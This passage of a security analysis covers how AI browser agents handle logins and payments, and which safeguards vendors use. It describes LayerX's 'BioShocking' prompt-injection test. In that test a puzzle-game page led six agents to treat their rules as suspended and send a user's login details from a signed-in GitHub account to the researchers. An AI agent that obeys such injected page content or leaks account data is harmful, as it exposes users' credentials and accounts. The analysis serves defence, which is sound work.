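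Agents can use password managers too. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, 1Password can fill in a login for Claude so that passwords and one-time codes never enter the model's context. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar arrangement with Google Password Manager, using permission that the user gives and can later withdraw. A model can't leak a password it has never had, but users could still get a message from it requesting one, so they need to know that such a request is never justified.

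### Paying without giving the agent a card number

Payment systems can hide card numbers in a similar way. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that OpenAI began rolling out in November. It works with dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is open to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro. The user adds a card once and approves each purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiration date, which the agent uses at checkout.

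Before approving a payment, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). Seeing the merchant's name matters because the payee was the hardest detail for the user to check in the Lento 4 example. A fingerprint confirms who is paying, but not that KM Retail is an honest shop. If it isn't, the user may be able to get the money back, because the real card keeps its protections for eligible disputes.

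A shop can check an agent more reliably than the user can check the shop. OpenAI asks websites to recognize Web Bot Auth, which signs an agent's requests to show where they come from. OpenAI acknowledges that some sites may still block agents and that fraud filters may reject legitimate purchases. The user may then have to finish the purchase by hand, and will have less reason to be suspicious the next time an agent asks them to do so.

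A bank or shop may also need proof of exactly what the user approved, which a signed payment authorization can provide. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, calls these authorizations mandates. In its original design, the shop signs the cart's contents and price, and the user's device then signs the user's approval. If the agent will buy something while the user is away, the user signs instructions in advance, which can include limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date.

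The signature protects the details the same way the digest does in the approval card by Kodathala and colleagues. If m stands for "KM Retail, Lento 4, €129", the device signs H(m). Later changing the payee or raising the price to €149 also changes H(m), so the signature no longer matches.

However, the signature is still valid if a false statement on a web page persuaded the user to approve the purchase. It could count against the user in a dispute, because it proves that they agreed. Instructions given in advance leave even more to the agent. An offer from a dishonest shop can meet the instruction "A Lento 4 for less than €150", so the user would also need to limit which shops the agent may use.

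Such instructions may become more important if people stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects its users to delegate more over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

### What agent browsers ask of their users

Three major vendors all keep saved or newly entered passwords away from the model, but they differ on payments.

| Product | Logging in | Paying |
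|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | The user fills in a secure form that the model can't see | The agent asks for confirmation in the chat |
| ChatGPT's dots with Wallet | Not part of Wallet | The user reviews the purchase and passes a security check |
| Gemini in Chrome | With permission, the password manager signs in | The agent asks first or hands the step to the user |
| Claude in Chrome | 1Password can fill in the login | Anthropic bars stock trading and investment transactions |

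The rules for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, changed the most. In July 2026, the browser didn't sign in to websites or complete payments, and any task that needed a sign-in or payment stopped, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added a sign-in form on August 25, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports.

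The agent now pauses when it reaches a supported login page. A second model checks the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing before the user sees the form. The user can look at the website's address, a preview of the form and the live page. Their password then goes directly to the remote browser, and OpenAI says it doesn't store the password.

The July rule made the product less useful but was easier for users to apply. They could treat any password request as illegitimate, because the browser had no use for a password. Genuine login requests are now normal, so users have to distinguish the secure form from a message in the chat. OpenAI tells users in its guide never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. The Model Context Protocol made the same tradeoff nine months earlier, when it made an exception to its flat ban by adding an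 approved route for secrets.

The second model could help against fake login pages like the one in LoginTrap, although OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often it catches them. The model has much less to detect when the login page is genuine and only the reason for logging in is false. The user also stays signed in until the session expires, so one unnecessary login can give the agent access to an account during later tasks.

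Payments in the cloud browser have a weaker safeguard than payments through Wallet. The agent asks for confirmation in the chat, and text from a web page may have influenced how it words the request. OpenAI can require a separate security check, as Wallet shows, at least for purchases that support one.

In Chrome, Gemini asks the user to take over steps they must complete themselves. The user clicks a button, does the step, and hands the task back. Gemini Spark, another Google agent that can work in the user's browser, prepares a booking and leaves the final confirmation to the user, Android Authority reports. Handing over these steps keeps card details away from the model, but the agent has still chosen the page. When Guardio tested Comet on a fake Walmart shop, the agent sometimes left the final step to the user.

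Google also has a separate model check the agent's actions. This model is isolated from untrusted content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. Google describes it as a check on actions, so it may not catch a false sign-in notice unless it also reviews what the agent tells the user.

Anthropic says Claude in Chrome is prohibited from entering sensitive data, but also lists this among the actions Claude asks about first. A flat prohibition would be clearer for users, for the same reason that the cloud browser's July rule was clearer.

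### BioShocking and the proposed remedy

All these rules apply when an agent needs a password or a payment, but an agent that is already signed in may need neither. LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated this on six products in a test called BioShocking, which it made public in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* names ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. The other three were Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

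LayerX built a web page disguised as a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers. The agents came to treat the usual rules as suspended and stealing login details as another step in the game. LayerX had put the details in a harmless text file in a GitHub account the user was signed in to. All six agents copied the details and sent them to the researchers, and none recognized this as a violation of its rules.

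The user never had to answer a question or type anything, so this was a leak rather than a relayed request. A passkey would not have helped, because the login had already happened.

LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the three smaller vendors didn't reply.

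OpenAI may have fixed the flaw by prompting the user before the agent reads data from signed-in accounts. TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* describes this fix, but in a question-and-answer box that appears to be automated, and the other two reports say only that OpenAI fixed the flaw. Users can no longer rely on the prompt in any case, because OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its functions into ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

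LayerX recommended that all the vendors add such a question, for example "I'm about to copy data from your GitHub repository. Continue?" This would probably have stopped the attack on a user who had only asked the agent to look at a puzzle. The question would be less effective if the task involved GitHub, because it omits where the data is going.

The wording also has to come from the software, not the model. An agent misled into treating its task as a game might tell the user that it needs a code to finish the puzzle. The safeguard against leaks would then pass the attacker's request on to the user.

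### The cost of one more question

Asking users to approve an agent's actions makes the most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Its value also depends on how often people refuse harmful actions. Participants in Yan's study stopped about 60% of the actions that went too far, but Anthropic's testers, who had many more prompts to answer, stopped only about 14% of the dangerous commands.

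Suppose that an agent asks the user every time it reads from a signed-in account, and that one read in 10,000 is part of an attack (an invented rate). If users stop 60% of attacks, they have to answer 10,000 / 0.6 ≈ 17,000 questions for each attack they stop, and if they stop 14%, about 71,000. At 16 seconds per question, roughly the median for the simplest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, that would take about 75 hours in the first case and 315 in the second. People would probably start clicking faster long before then, which would make them miss more attacks.

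Users would spend far less time answering questions per attack stopped if the software asked only when data from a signed-in account was about to go to a site they hadn't mentioned. If one such transfer in 100 were part of an attack and users stopped 60% of those attacks, they would answer about 170 questions for each attack stopped, which would take about 45 minutes. Dealing with stolen login details for a company's code could easily take longer than that. Preventing such a theft might even justify the 75 hours, but people would be very unlikely to keep reading the questions carefully.

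The software can also block some actions without asking the user. SecurityWeek reports that LayerX recommended limits on what agents can do, along with confirmations and checks for manipulated context. Chrome already limits its agent to websites relevant to the task. A puzzle page doesn't need the contents of a GitHub account, so a browser with such a limit could block the transfer.

Such limits depend on the task being narrow enough to show which sites are relevant. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI advised Atlas users against broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. After an instruction like that, almost any website could be relevant, and the user would have little reason to find any of the agent's questions strange.
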